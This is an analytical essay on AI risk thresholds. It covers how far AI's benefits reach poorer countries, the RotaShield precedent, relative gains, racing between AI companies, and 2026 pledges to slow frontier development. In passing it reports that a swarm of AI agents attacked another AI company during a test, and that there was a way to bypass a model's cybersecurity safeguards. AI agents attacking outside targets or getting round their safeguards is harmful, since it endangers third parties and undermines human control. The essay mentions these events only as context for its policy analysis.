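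### What the threshold model leaves out

The model compares AI with no AI, but a developer country may believe that if it holds back, a rival will deploy instead. U0 is then the wrong baseline. Tan shows how this can turn danger into a reason to deploy. If a country thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, going first seems to reduce the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points. If the country values avoiding ruin at 100, going first is worth an extra 10, in addition to the prize. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows as ruin gets worse, so the countries most worried about catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry. If each side believes its own system is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

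Rivalry doesn't always lead to a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all economically relevant work, or to pause for safety. It sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of experts, and assumes that pausing gives maximum safety but slows a state down. The best choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence.

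When the states are nearly level and care more about losing than about catastrophe, both race. When catastrophe seems bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too, or the leader may pause while the state behind races to catch up.

The severity of a catastrophe can therefore stop a race in the model by Roussel and colleagues, unlike in Tan's. The difference arises because a state that pauses in their model can make catastrophe less likely, and may still win if its lead is big enough. Their paper is a preprint, and their model depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be, which may differ from how bad it would really be.

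Rivalry can lead countries to take too much risk even when the diffusion share is high. In the last row of the first table, the developer's own threshold is 18.8% and the planner's is 23.7%, but a race might push the actual risk to 30%. Diffusion does make a race less likely. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks, and that advantage shrinks when benefits spill over to the loser. If those benefits also reach the rest of the world, they raise the risk that the planner would accept and weaken the pressure on countries to exceed their own thresholds.

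## How far the benefits of AI reach other countries

In the two-group example, the developer country accepts too much risk if the diffusion share is below 0.73. Nobody can yet measure the share for advanced AI. The available evidence, from earlier technologies and from how people use AI today, suggests that the share for poorer countries is probably below 0.73.

People in other countries can benefit from AI most directly by using it, as when a teacher in Nairobi uses an American chatbot for little or no money. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without asking permission. People who never use AI can also benefit if it makes imported goods cheaper or leads to a medicine that their clinic can buy. Methods spread too, because engineers elsewhere read the published research, work out how a product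 was built and make their own.

Some of the channels through which AI benefits other countries are much easier for a developer country to close than others. A company can quickly switch off a chatbot, but nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded or scientific results that are already published.

### What earlier technologies show

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators in American business have captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation since the Second World War. Their share starts at about 7% and shrinks over time. The estimate counts only profits above the normal return on an investment of similar risk, so innovators earn more from their inventions than 2.2% suggests,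 but most of the gain still goes to other people.

Investors may expect innovators to keep far more than this. Nordhaus gives a hypothetical example based on the technology boom of the late 1990s. If productivity growth in the "new economy" had jumped from 5% to 15% a year and its entrepreneurs could have kept 90% of the surplus, the value of their companies would have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Innovators had historically kept far less than 90%, so high share prices for AI companies are weak evidence that those companies will keep most of what AI produces.

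Nordhaus's estimate counts against Leigh's claim that firms capture much of the upside of risky technologies, at least if AI resembles earlier innovations. It is weaker evidence about how much of the benefit a country keeps, because the remaining 98% goes to customers, workers and rival firms, many of them in the innovator's own country. If all of them were, the diffusion share would be zero even though the innovator had kept almost nothing.

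The best evidence on how technology's benefits spread between countries is historical. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) used two centuries of data to separate how soon a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there use it. Poor countries used to get new technologies much later than rich ones. That delay has shrunk, but poor countries have fallen further behind in intensity of use. A country may get its first tractors or computers fairly soon and still have very few per person decades later.

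The slow arrival of new technologies explains a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and shallow use of them explains the divergence in the twentieth. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri calculated that changes in how technology spread account for 80% of the income gap that has opened between rich and poor countries since 1820.

Between 1820 and 2000, income per person rose nearly twentyfold in Western countries and between five- and sixfold elsewhere. If new technology from the West caused all of this growth, the diffusion share for modern growth as a whole was a little under 0.6 (ln 5.5 divided by ln 19). This figure is crude because it attributes the effects of colonial rule, war and bad government to technology, and it leaves out much of the recent growth in China and India, which would raise it. Still, it is below 0.73, even though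 these technologies made almost everyone much richer.

In economic theory, the share of benefits that reaches other countries can also be higher. *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2017) models a group of countries that draw on the same world technology frontier. When a country allows a bigger gap between the rewards for success and failure, its entrepreneurs try harder and the frontier advances faster. Every country can use the resulting technology, including those that protect their people from failure.

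Under plausible assumptions, some countries become technology leaders with a "cutthroat" form of capitalism, while others choose a "cuddly" form and rely on the leaders' inventions. In *Can't We All Be More Like Scandinavians?*, an earlier version of the same work, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2012) argue that the cuddly countries are poorer but may have higher welfare. A leader would not gain by switching to the cuddly form, because the others would not take over its role and technology would advance more slowly. Strong unions can therefore benefit a country by keeping it cuddly while another country is cutthroat.

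If a tolerance for AI risk takes the place of harsh incentives in the model, the developer country's choice could benefit everyone else. The comparison is limited because a leader's inequality hurts its own people, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill people in the countries that had relied on its inventions. But the model gives a reason why the diffusion share could be high. If other countries always stay the same percentage behind the frontier, any proportional gain at the frontier eventually reaches them in full, so the share is 1 after some delay. However, Comin and Mestieri found that the intensity of technology use in poor countries has not kept pace in this way.

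### Who uses AI now

AI seems to be repeating the pattern of early arrival and shallow use. Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, meaning tools such as chatbots that produce text, images or code. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that 24.7% used it in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South in the second half of 2025. *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) reports 27.5% and 15.4% for the first quarter of 2026.

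Microsoft describes this as a widening gap. The gap did widen in percentage points, because use rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in the South. The ratio barely changed, with use in the South going from 57% of the Northern rate at the first date to 56% at the second.

Other rich countries have no trouble getting access to AI. The United States builds many of the leading models but ranks only 21st for use, at 31.3%, behind the United Arab Emirates (70.1%), Norway (48.6%) and France (47.8%). If the benefits depended only on use, people in these three countries would gain more from American AI than Americans do.

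The figures are less encouraging for poorer countries. If AI raised every user's income by the same percentage, the diffusion share between the United States and the Global South would be 15.4 divided by 31.3, or 0.49. The true share could easily be lower, because poor countries have in the past fallen behind in how heavily they use new technology, which these figures don't measure. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) explains that the figures count people who have used a generative AI product, so someone who has asked a chatbot a few questions counts the same as a programmer who works with one all day.

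The share could also be higher, because people can benefit from AI without using it. A farmer who has never used AI may buy a seed variety that researchers developed with it, and a usage survey would miss that benefit. There is also little reason to expect every user to gain the same percentage. A ratio of user numbers is therefore a poor substitute for measuring incomes, but it does show where people benefit least from using AI themselves.

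Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* gives some reasons for the gap. AI depends on electricity, internet connections and computing, and nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use it. The gap widens sharply in countries where GDP per person is below $20,000, and in some of the least developed countries in Africa and Asia, fewer than 10% of working-age people use AI. Language matters too. People in Malawi and Laos use AI less than their incomes and internet access would predict, and most people in both countries speak languages with little digital text for models to learn from.

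### The benefits of extra speed

Even a perfect estimate of the diffusion share would not fully settle how fast to develop AI. Suppose advanced AI will arrive eventually, and a developer country can get it sooner by accepting more risk. Only the benefits of getting it sooner count in favour of the extra risk, because people will receive the rest anyway. AI might do enormous good in Africa over the next century, but very little of it might depend on whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2031.

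A fixed delay between countries makes little difference to how much other countries gain from faster AI development. If Indonesia always gets new AI five years after the United States, then developing it a year earlier means Indonesia also gets it a year earlier. But some people lack other things they need to use AI. A village that will first get electricity in 2040 can't use a chatbot before then, however quickly American companies develop one.

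In the two-group example, suppose the total diffusion share is 1, so that AI eventually raises everyone's consumption fourfold, and that everyone has 40 years left to live and doesn't discount the future. For someone in the developer country, getting AI a year sooner adds ln 4, or 1.39, to that year's welfare. Remaining lifetime welfare with AI is 40 × 7.39, or about 295, so the extra year of benefits justifies accepting an extra risk of death of about 1.39/295, or 0.47%. The extra risk the planner would accept depends on how many people elsewhere would also get their benefits a year sooner.

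| People elsewhere who benefit a year sooner | Extra risk the developer would accept | Extra risk the planner would accept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47% | 0.59% |
| Half | 0.47% | 0.31% |
| A quarter | 0.47% | 0.17% |
| None | 0.47% | 0.02% |

With a total diffusion share of 1, the developer is too cautious when it chooses between AI and no AI. If it is choosing how fast to go, it is too cautious only when the extra speed helps more than about 78% of the people elsewhere. The developer can therefore move too fast even when the total share is high.

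Nearly four billion people is about half the population outside the United States. If extra speed did nothing for the people who lack the basics and fully helped everyone else, the planner would be in the table's second row, and the developer would be accepting too much risk. This probably overstates the problem, because many of these people will have electricity and an internet connection before AI becomes powerful enough to threaten human survival. They might also benefit from new medicines without being online, and AI could make power and phone networks cheaper to build.

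Some evidence suggests that newer models bring in people whom older ones served badly. Use grew quickly in Asia in early 2026, especially in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, and Microsoft attributes part of the growth to improved capabilities in Asian languages. This growth may not have required more dangerous AI, since improving a model's Thai presumably doesn't make it capable of killing everyone. Poorer countries may be able to get much of the available gain without a new frontier model. AI companies and governments could bring the Global South up to the North's present rate of use mainly by extending existing technology to another 12% of its working-age people.

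Speed matters more for benefits that only very advanced AI could deliver, such as cures for diseases that human researchers don't understand. When people in any country get these benefits may depend mainly on when the first such system is built, although patients in poor countries often wait longer for new medicines.

### How governments can change the diffusion share

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could close the direct channel at very short notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order the company received on 12 June to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

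Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the government first let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, then lifted all controls on 30 June after the company added safeguards. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to a wider group of partners, some of them abroad.

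The order can't have changed the diffusion share much, since it was short-lived, covered two models and also cut off Americans. It matters more as a precedent. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, American developers may have to suspend their flagship products with little warning. Foreign customers can draw the same conclusion. A hospital in another country has less reason to reorganise its work around a model it could lose overnight, and without reorganising, its use of AI is likely to stay shallow.

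A longer ban that applied only to foreigners would have a larger effect on the gap. In the original two-group example, cutting the diffusion share from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the planner's threshold by about 6 percentage points and leaves the developer's unchanged. Foreigners would face the same danger and get less benefit. A government could reply that restricting access also reduces the danger by keeping powerful tools from hostile users. This is a fair point about cyberattacks, and was apparently the reason for the June order. Restricting access does less to reduce the risk that a developer loses control of its own system, which could happen without any foreign customers.

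Other countries responded by looking for AI that Washington could not cut off. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, urged Indian organisations to adopt smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026). He did not want the government to spend tens of billions of dollars on a rival to the leading American models, because he thought the money had far better uses. Pratyush Kumar, head of the Indian AI company Sarvam, warned AI users not to confuse access with ownership.

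The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about what to do. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint European investment on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with models such as Fable 5. He preferred to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wanted several European providers because he thought nobody should rely on companies to keep publishing their weights.

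Röttger's idea is a form of benefit sharing because it would commit the developer country in advance to letting others use what it builds. Tan's proposal to share the prize between rivals is another. A developer country could also transfer money, or pay for the electricity and connections that poorer countries lack.

In the two-group example, if the developer country gives a tenth of its gain in consumption to everyone else in equal shares, the diffusion share rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The planner's threshold rises from 13.9% to 14.4% because the world gains more from success, and the developer's falls from 18.8% to 17.9% because its own people gain less. The gap shrinks from about 5 percentage points to 3.5. Closing it would take about 35% of the developer's gain, which is far more than rich countries now give in aid.

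If AI companies keep only a few per cent of the surplus, as Nordhaus estimated past innovators did, even a very heavy tax on their excess profits would leave most of the gain untaxed. Such a scheme would then achieve more through general taxation or by keeping access to AI open and cheap. If AI companies keep far more than that, taxing their profits becomes more promising.

Once a developer country has taken the risk, it has little reason to keep a promise to share the benefits, and foreigners have little means of forcing it to. Such a promise should therefore raise the planner's threshold only as far as it is credible. After the June order, some foreign governments may want more than a promise.

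### RotaShield, a vaccine that one rich country rejected

A rich country may instead be more cautious than is good for other countries. RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, is a useful test of this idea. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and American regulators licensed the vaccine in August 1998. Some vaccinated babies then developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, puts the risk at one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. Almost all patients recover fully with prompt treatment. In October 1999 the official advisory committee stopped recommending the vaccine, and its manufacturer, Wyeth, took it off the market.

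Rotavirus killed 20 to 40 people a year in the United States, where doctors could easily treat dehydration. Worldwide it killed around half a million or more, nearly all of them children in poorer countries. According to VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*, the bioethicist Charles Weijer estimated that the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield would have caused 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year at worst, compared with the 600,000 caused by the virus. He thought it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard in a country where one child in 200 died of the infection.

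Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, consider the withdrawal of RotaShield prudent for the United States but argue that the failure to test and use the vaccine elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), which draws on committee transcripts and interviews with former officials, describes the effects abroad as foreseen but unintended by American officials. It also finds that the officials were trying to protect public confidence in American vaccination generally, during several other vaccine controversies. The decision therefore did not rest only on the vaccine's risks and benefits for Americans.

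Whether the withdrawal led to millions of deaths depends on what would have happened without it. Six months before Wyeth suspended distribution, MIT Technology Review's *Science Triumphs, Market Fails* (1999) already said that poor countries might wait many years for the vaccine. It cost $38 a dose in the United States, and each child needed three doses. MIT Technology Review's *The Vaccine That Almost Wasn't* (2005) reports that at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2000, some health ministers from developing countries were reluctant to use the vaccine. Wyeth had done most of its trials in the United States and Finland, and oral vaccines often work less well in poorer countries, so the ministers had no reliable evidence that it would protect children in their countries.

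Later vaccines spread slowly too. Mexico gave GSK's rotavirus vaccine, Rotarix, its first approval in 2004, and Merck's rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, reached the American market in 2006. But Bhan and Green report that by July 2011 no low-income country had added a rotavirus vaccine to its national programme, even though the World Health Organization's experts recommended the vaccines.

Suppose RotaShield would have prevented half of rotavirus deaths among the children who received it. Giving it to every child would have saved about 300,000 lives a year and, in Weijer's worst case, caused 2,000 to 3,000 deaths. Giving it to only a tenth of children would have saved 30,000 and caused 200 to 300. The vaccine looks worth using in both cases, because it saves about 100 lives for each death it causes. But withdrawing it loses only a tenth as many lives a year in the second case, which is more realistic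 for the early years because the vaccine's successors spread slowly. At that rate, the loss would have taken decades to reach a million lives.

The withdrawal still did harm by ending work that might have produced better evidence or a safer way to use the vaccine. Intussusception was concentrated among infants who got their first dose at 90 days or older, and researchers in a later trial in Ghana gave babies both doses before 60 days. Poor countries had relied on a company that designed its product for American customers, and when those customers no longer wanted it, there was no one to continue the work.

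The comparison supports part of the case for more AI risk. People elsewhere can have so much more to gain from a technology that a rich country's risk threshold is too low for them. But this result depended on an extreme difference in need. Bhan and Green put the burden of disease in developing countries at about 10,000 times that in the United States, and nobody has shown that AI's benefits would be nearly as uneven.

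The RotaShield case is a poor guide to extinction risk because each country could decide for itself whether to use the vaccine. India could have used it while the United States refused it, with no danger to American babies. But a country that accepts a risk of human extinction imposes that risk on every other country. Doctors also had a measured rate of complications to work from, and could have stopped using the vaccine if it had proved more dangerous than expected. With AI, a government would have to judge the risk before anyone had seen the harm, and the first case could kill everyone.

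## When one country's gain is another's loss

A developer country could keep or share the benefits of AI discussed so far. AI might also bring it gains at other countries' expense. If an American company uses AI to take a customer from a French one, much of the American company's gain is the French company's loss. A government that counts only Americans sees a benefit worth some risk, while a planner who counts both countries sees little overall benefit.

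Power is relative in the same way. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha writes that Amodei expects advanced AI to become a source of economic, military, scientific, intelligence and diplomatic power. But if AI helps one country win a dispute, another country loses it.

### How relative gains raise a nation's threshold

Suppose the world has two countries with equal populations, and each has a welfare of 100 without AI. One of them develops AI, and if it succeeds, welfare in both rises to 110. Both countries and the planner then have a risk threshold of 9.1%. Now suppose that success also lets the developer take a prize from its rival, so that the developer gains as much welfare as the rival loses.

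| Size of the prize | Developer's welfare after success | Rival's welfare after success | Developer's threshold | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 115 | 105 | 13.0% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 120 | 100 | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| 15 | 125 | 95 | 20.0% | 9.1% |

The total after success is 220 in every row, so the planner's threshold never changes, while the developer's threshold more than doubles. In the last row, the rival would be better off without AI even with no chance of catastrophe.

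A small developer country can gain a lot per person from a small loss to each person elsewhere. In the earlier example, where 4% of the world's people live in the developer country and the diffusion share is 0.5, a loss of 0.01 units of welfare for each person elsewhere would provide a gain of 0.24 for each person in the developer country. This would raise the developer's threshold from 18.8% to 21.3% but leave the planner's at 13.9%.

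In practice, one country's gain rarely equals other countries' losses. When a company wins customers with a better product, the customers gain too, and the planner counts their gain. Monopoly profits are closer to a pure transfer, but if the foreign buyers are poorer than the company's owners, the same money is worth more to the buyers. Suppose everyone outside the developer country pays 1% of their consumption to AI companies there. With logarithmic utility, this raises the developer's threshold by about 0.3 percentage points and lowers the planner's by about 0.15. High prices also stop some people from using AI, a loss that benefits no one.

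A planner might also care who wins a contest for power. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, which he repeats in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is partly about this. If authoritarian states building AI first would make people everywhere worse off, the planner should accept some extra risk to prevent it. But that argument doesn't cover the benefits Americans would get from imposing their preferences on other countries, and leaders in Beijing presumably believe the world would be better off if China led.

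Relative gains have a particularly strong effect on the choice of pace. Most of the ordinary benefits of AI arrive eventually, whoever builds it, but a country that comes second may lose the relative gains for good. In the earlier example, the developer country would accept an extra 0.47% risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner. If being first also gave its people 2% more to consume for 40 years, it would accept about 0.74%. A 3.5% advantage over the same period would be worth as much to them as the extra year of AI.

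### Losses in countries that export labour

AI can also make people abroad poorer even when nobody is trying to beat them. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could reverse the gains that developing countries have made from joining the world economy. Many of these countries have abundant labour, which would earn less if AI let companies produce the same things with fewer workers. AI may also reduce the need for raw materials, and it may favour markets where a few winners, mostly in rich countries, take nearly everything.

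Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila $10 for an hour of work, then replaces it with an AI system that does the same work for $2. The bank saves $8. If the worker's next best job pays $4 an hour, the worker loses $6. Measured in money, the world is $2 better off. But if the worker consumes a fifth as much as the Americans who receive the saving, with logarithmic utility each dollar matters five times as much to the worker. The loss of $6 then outweighs the gain of $8 by nearly four to one, but the American government would count only the gain.

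India and the Philippines are the obvious places to worry about. In 2025, their trade associations counted nearly six million workers in India's technology and outsourcing industry and nearly two million in the Philippine one. Those workers make up less than half a percent of India's population and less than 2% of the Philippines'. Even if AI replaced all of them, their own losses would hardly change an average over billions of people. The effect would be much larger if they then competed for other jobs and pushed down wages there, or if poorer countries lost the chance to get richer by selling services abroad.

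In the two-group example with a diffusion share of 0.5, AI doubles consumption outside the developer country. The next table shows how much it could matter if consumption instead falls by 20% for some of the people there.

| People elsewhere who lose from AI | Diffusion share | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 13.9% |
| A tenth | 0.43 | 12.4% |
| A third | 0.28 | 8.8% |
| Two thirds | 0.06 | 2.9% |

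The developer's threshold is 18.8% in every row, so the gap widens from about 5 percentage points to 16. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and cheaper goods and better medicine could still leave many displaced workers better off. But we can't settle this with the usual evidence on how widely people use AI, because a call-centre worker in Manila may use a chatbot every day and still lose her job to one.

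### Shulman and Barnett on who bears the danger

The conflict between private and collective interest also arises among the companies that build AI. In a May 2025 comment on Nate Sharpe's Effective Altruism Forum essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, used Jones's model to argue that this conflict is small. He was disagreeing with Sharpe, who thought that competition was pushing everyone to go faster than they would like.

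In that model, the people who benefit from faster AI also face the risk of extinction. Barnett thinks this is realistic. A factory can dump its waste on people downstream, but extinction would kill an AI company's own founders and engineers too, and make its shares worthless. Higher incomes and new medicines would reach far more people than the winning company's staff. Each company's private calculation therefore already includes much of what matters to society. If companies seem to be racing, he says, it's because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much growth is worth.

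Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied that Barnett had left out relative gains (*All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*). Shulman points out that Elon Musk helped found and fund OpenAI largely because he feared what Google's leaders would do with AGI. States have similar fears about each other. Money is also at stake, because a company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn 50% margins.

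Shulman argues that a company in this position reasons that its people will be "just as dead either way" if AI wipes out humanity, and that its rivals are at least as dangerous. It therefore counts only the risk it adds to theirs, and accepts a bit more for a better chance of winning. Its rivals do the same. Each addition looks minor compared with the existing danger, but the next company then counts it as part of that existing danger.

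Suppose five companies will each score 100 if humanity survives. Any of them can skip a safety test, which adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe and so lowers every company's expected score by about 1 point. Skipping also improves a company's position by 3 points if the others run their tests, and keeps it from falling 3 points behind if they don't. Every company therefore skips its test, and each loses about 5 points without getting ahead.

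In this example, all five companies bear the full danger, as Barnett says they do, but they still take a risk that each of them would pay to avoid. Sharing the danger therefore isn't enough to prevent a race. His argument holds only if the gains from winning are also small.

Barnett argues that they are small, or at least ordinary. He thinks Musk is unusual, and that executives such as Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft mainly want profits and market share. His view has some merit, because people who are already very rich gain little from more consumption but could still lose their lives. With γ = 1, a founder who consumes a thousand times as much as the average American would accept a 5.1% risk of death to double that consumption, compared with 10.4% for the average American. With γ = 2, the founder would accept only about 0.014%, even for unlimited wealth. But if the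 very rich accept less risk for money, it is harder to explain by money alone why people who say the risk is 10% or more keep building AI. They may expect AI to lengthen their lives, or want to do good, or want to be the ones who win.

The two also disagree about what happens when companies hold different beliefs. Shulman thinks that the least worried company sets the level of risk, and that the others then add to it. Barnett replies that letting the most optimistic party decide is harmful only if the project is bad, and that if the project is good, the greater danger is that the most pessimistic party blocks it. That is true, but the dispute is about whether AI is a good project at a given speed.

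By the end, their positions were closer than they had first seemed. Barnett accepted that competition speeds up AI development and may lead companies to take more risk, but he denied that the effect is big enough to make the best pace for society meaningfully slower than the actual one. Shulman thought that without rivals, most AI leaders who expect to build AGI would take an extra year or two for safety work, but he didn't claim that companies or governments would want a permanent ban. Neither estimated how much risk competition adds.

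Barnett also pointed to a spillover in the other direction. When a government slows AI with export controls, tariffs or regulation, the harm falls on people all over the world, while the politicians responsible get the credit at home. Relative gains can be a motive here too, since a country may restrict AI exports mainly to keep its lead.

### What AI companies asked for in 2026

Barnett proposed a test of his view. If AI companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, they would lobby for international limits while going as fast as they could. As far as he knew in 2025, they weren't lobbying for such limits.

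In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Their statement describes the problem much as Shulman does, with each company and country under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". But the statement is from employees rather than companies, and they asked for the means to slow down without calling for a slowdown.

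Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed on its own to having the evaluators. To reach an agreement with other companies, it would need government help, possibly including limited antitrust exemptions, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains.

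The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were among those who agreed. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that any of these companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, but the companies' proposals depended on mutual cooperation and, to some extent, regulation.

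By Barnett's own test, this counts against him, but it doesn't show that he was wrong in 2025, because the companies' beliefs have changed since then. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because in 2026 AI began to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. This fits Barnett's claim that a company's preferred speed depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Shulman's account better explains how companies acted on their new beliefs, since a company with no fear of rivals could simply have slowed down.

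Some companies slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They want shared safety standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable rules. They also decided to publish how well OpenAI's models predict text, a commercially sensitive measure, as a step towards a common yardstick.

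Amodei's second essay, published the same day, comes closest to quantifying the effect of competition. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Until then, Anthropic will wait 14 days. It therefore supports a delay four to six times as long if its rivals must wait too. The comparison is rough, because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless.

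Anthropic's delay of its next training run may also set it back by less than six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company is continuing smaller research projects, which will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic had listed its shares only eleven days before the announcement. The shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that caution would ruin the company.

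Companies can have selfish reasons to ask for rules. Strict regulation often hurts small competitors most, although Amodei's proposed law would exempt them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also backs three bills on China and wants to keep export controls on chips. Those controls would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals without restricting Anthropic, so support for them is poor evidence that the company wants restraint for everyone. Support for a waiting period that would bind Anthropic itself is better evidence.

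If these companies do want everyone to slow down, competition has pushed them past the pace they would choose together. The global planner might still prefer a faster or slower pace than that. The planner's choice depends heavily on how far the benefits of AI would reach people in Nigeria or Indonesia, and the companies' preferences contain almost no information about this.

National governments have been less willing than companies to give up relative gains. Huamani and Chan list global competition and pushback from Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown, and say the White House doesn't want to lose its edge over China. Even Amodei promised in September that companies could pace themselves without sacrificing the American lead. The White House accord's signatories agreed on 3 December to dates for board reviews and internal controls, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, but neither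 these measures nor the external auditors limit how fast a company may develop AI.

Shulman opposes one country slowing down alone, because a smaller American lead would leave less time for safety work when it matters most. A commenter called Larks replied that China might choose to slow down too, since it would have less reason to hurry, or might slow down anyway because it copies American models. Larks also suggested that a pause by one country could give the other a commanding lead, and with it more time for safety work than anyone had before. Shulman thought it unlikely that China would choose to slow down or that a pause would give the other country a commanding lead. He accepted that copying matters somewhat, but still expected the gap between the two countries to close.

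Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states would then no longer be a reason to continue developing AI. If he still opposed a pause, his reason would have to be AI's benefits or his confidence that companies can build it safely, and a planner would weigh both too.

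## Whether faster growth is worth more to poorer countries

Relative gains make a developer country accept more risk than the global planner would. Poverty outside that country may have the opposite effect by raising the risk the planner would accept, because the same percentage rise in consumption could be worth more to poor people than to rich people.

If AI raises consumption by 10%, an American who consumes $40,000 a year gains $4,000, and someone elsewhere who consumes $8,000 gains $800. With γ = 1, both gains add the same amount of welfare, so the poorer person accepts more risk only because they have less to lose. With γ = 2, the $800 adds five times as much welfare as the $4,000, so the poorer person also has more to gain.

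Jones draws a similar conclusion in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He thinks people in the poorest countries and Americans on low incomes would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards, while rich or very risk-averse people would be much less willing.

Jones's calculations start from average American consumption. We can repeat them for people who start poorer, using the model in which each year of AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of extinction. In this model, people want to stop the AI when v(c) reaches 10. For a given γ, this happens at the same level of consumption whatever level they started from, so poorer people want to run the AI for longer. The first row of the table gives Jones's results, and the other rows assume that consumption grows at the same rate everywhere (a diffusion share of 1).

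| Starting consumption | Best total risk, γ = 1 | Best total risk, γ = 2 | Best total risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| $20,000 | 37% | 11% | 9% |
| $8,000 | 43% | 19% | No sensible answer |

Higher curvature (γ) makes everyone more cautious, but it affects Americans most. Someone who starts at $8,000 would accept about 1.3 times as much risk as an American if γ = 1, and more than four times as much if γ = 2. Economists who favour a high γ, and therefore think Americans should be careful with AI, should also expect a bigger difference between the risks that rich and poor people would accept.

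### Where the model breaks down

With γ = 2 and Jones's figure of 6 for the United States, the value of a year of life is:

v(c) = 7c − 1

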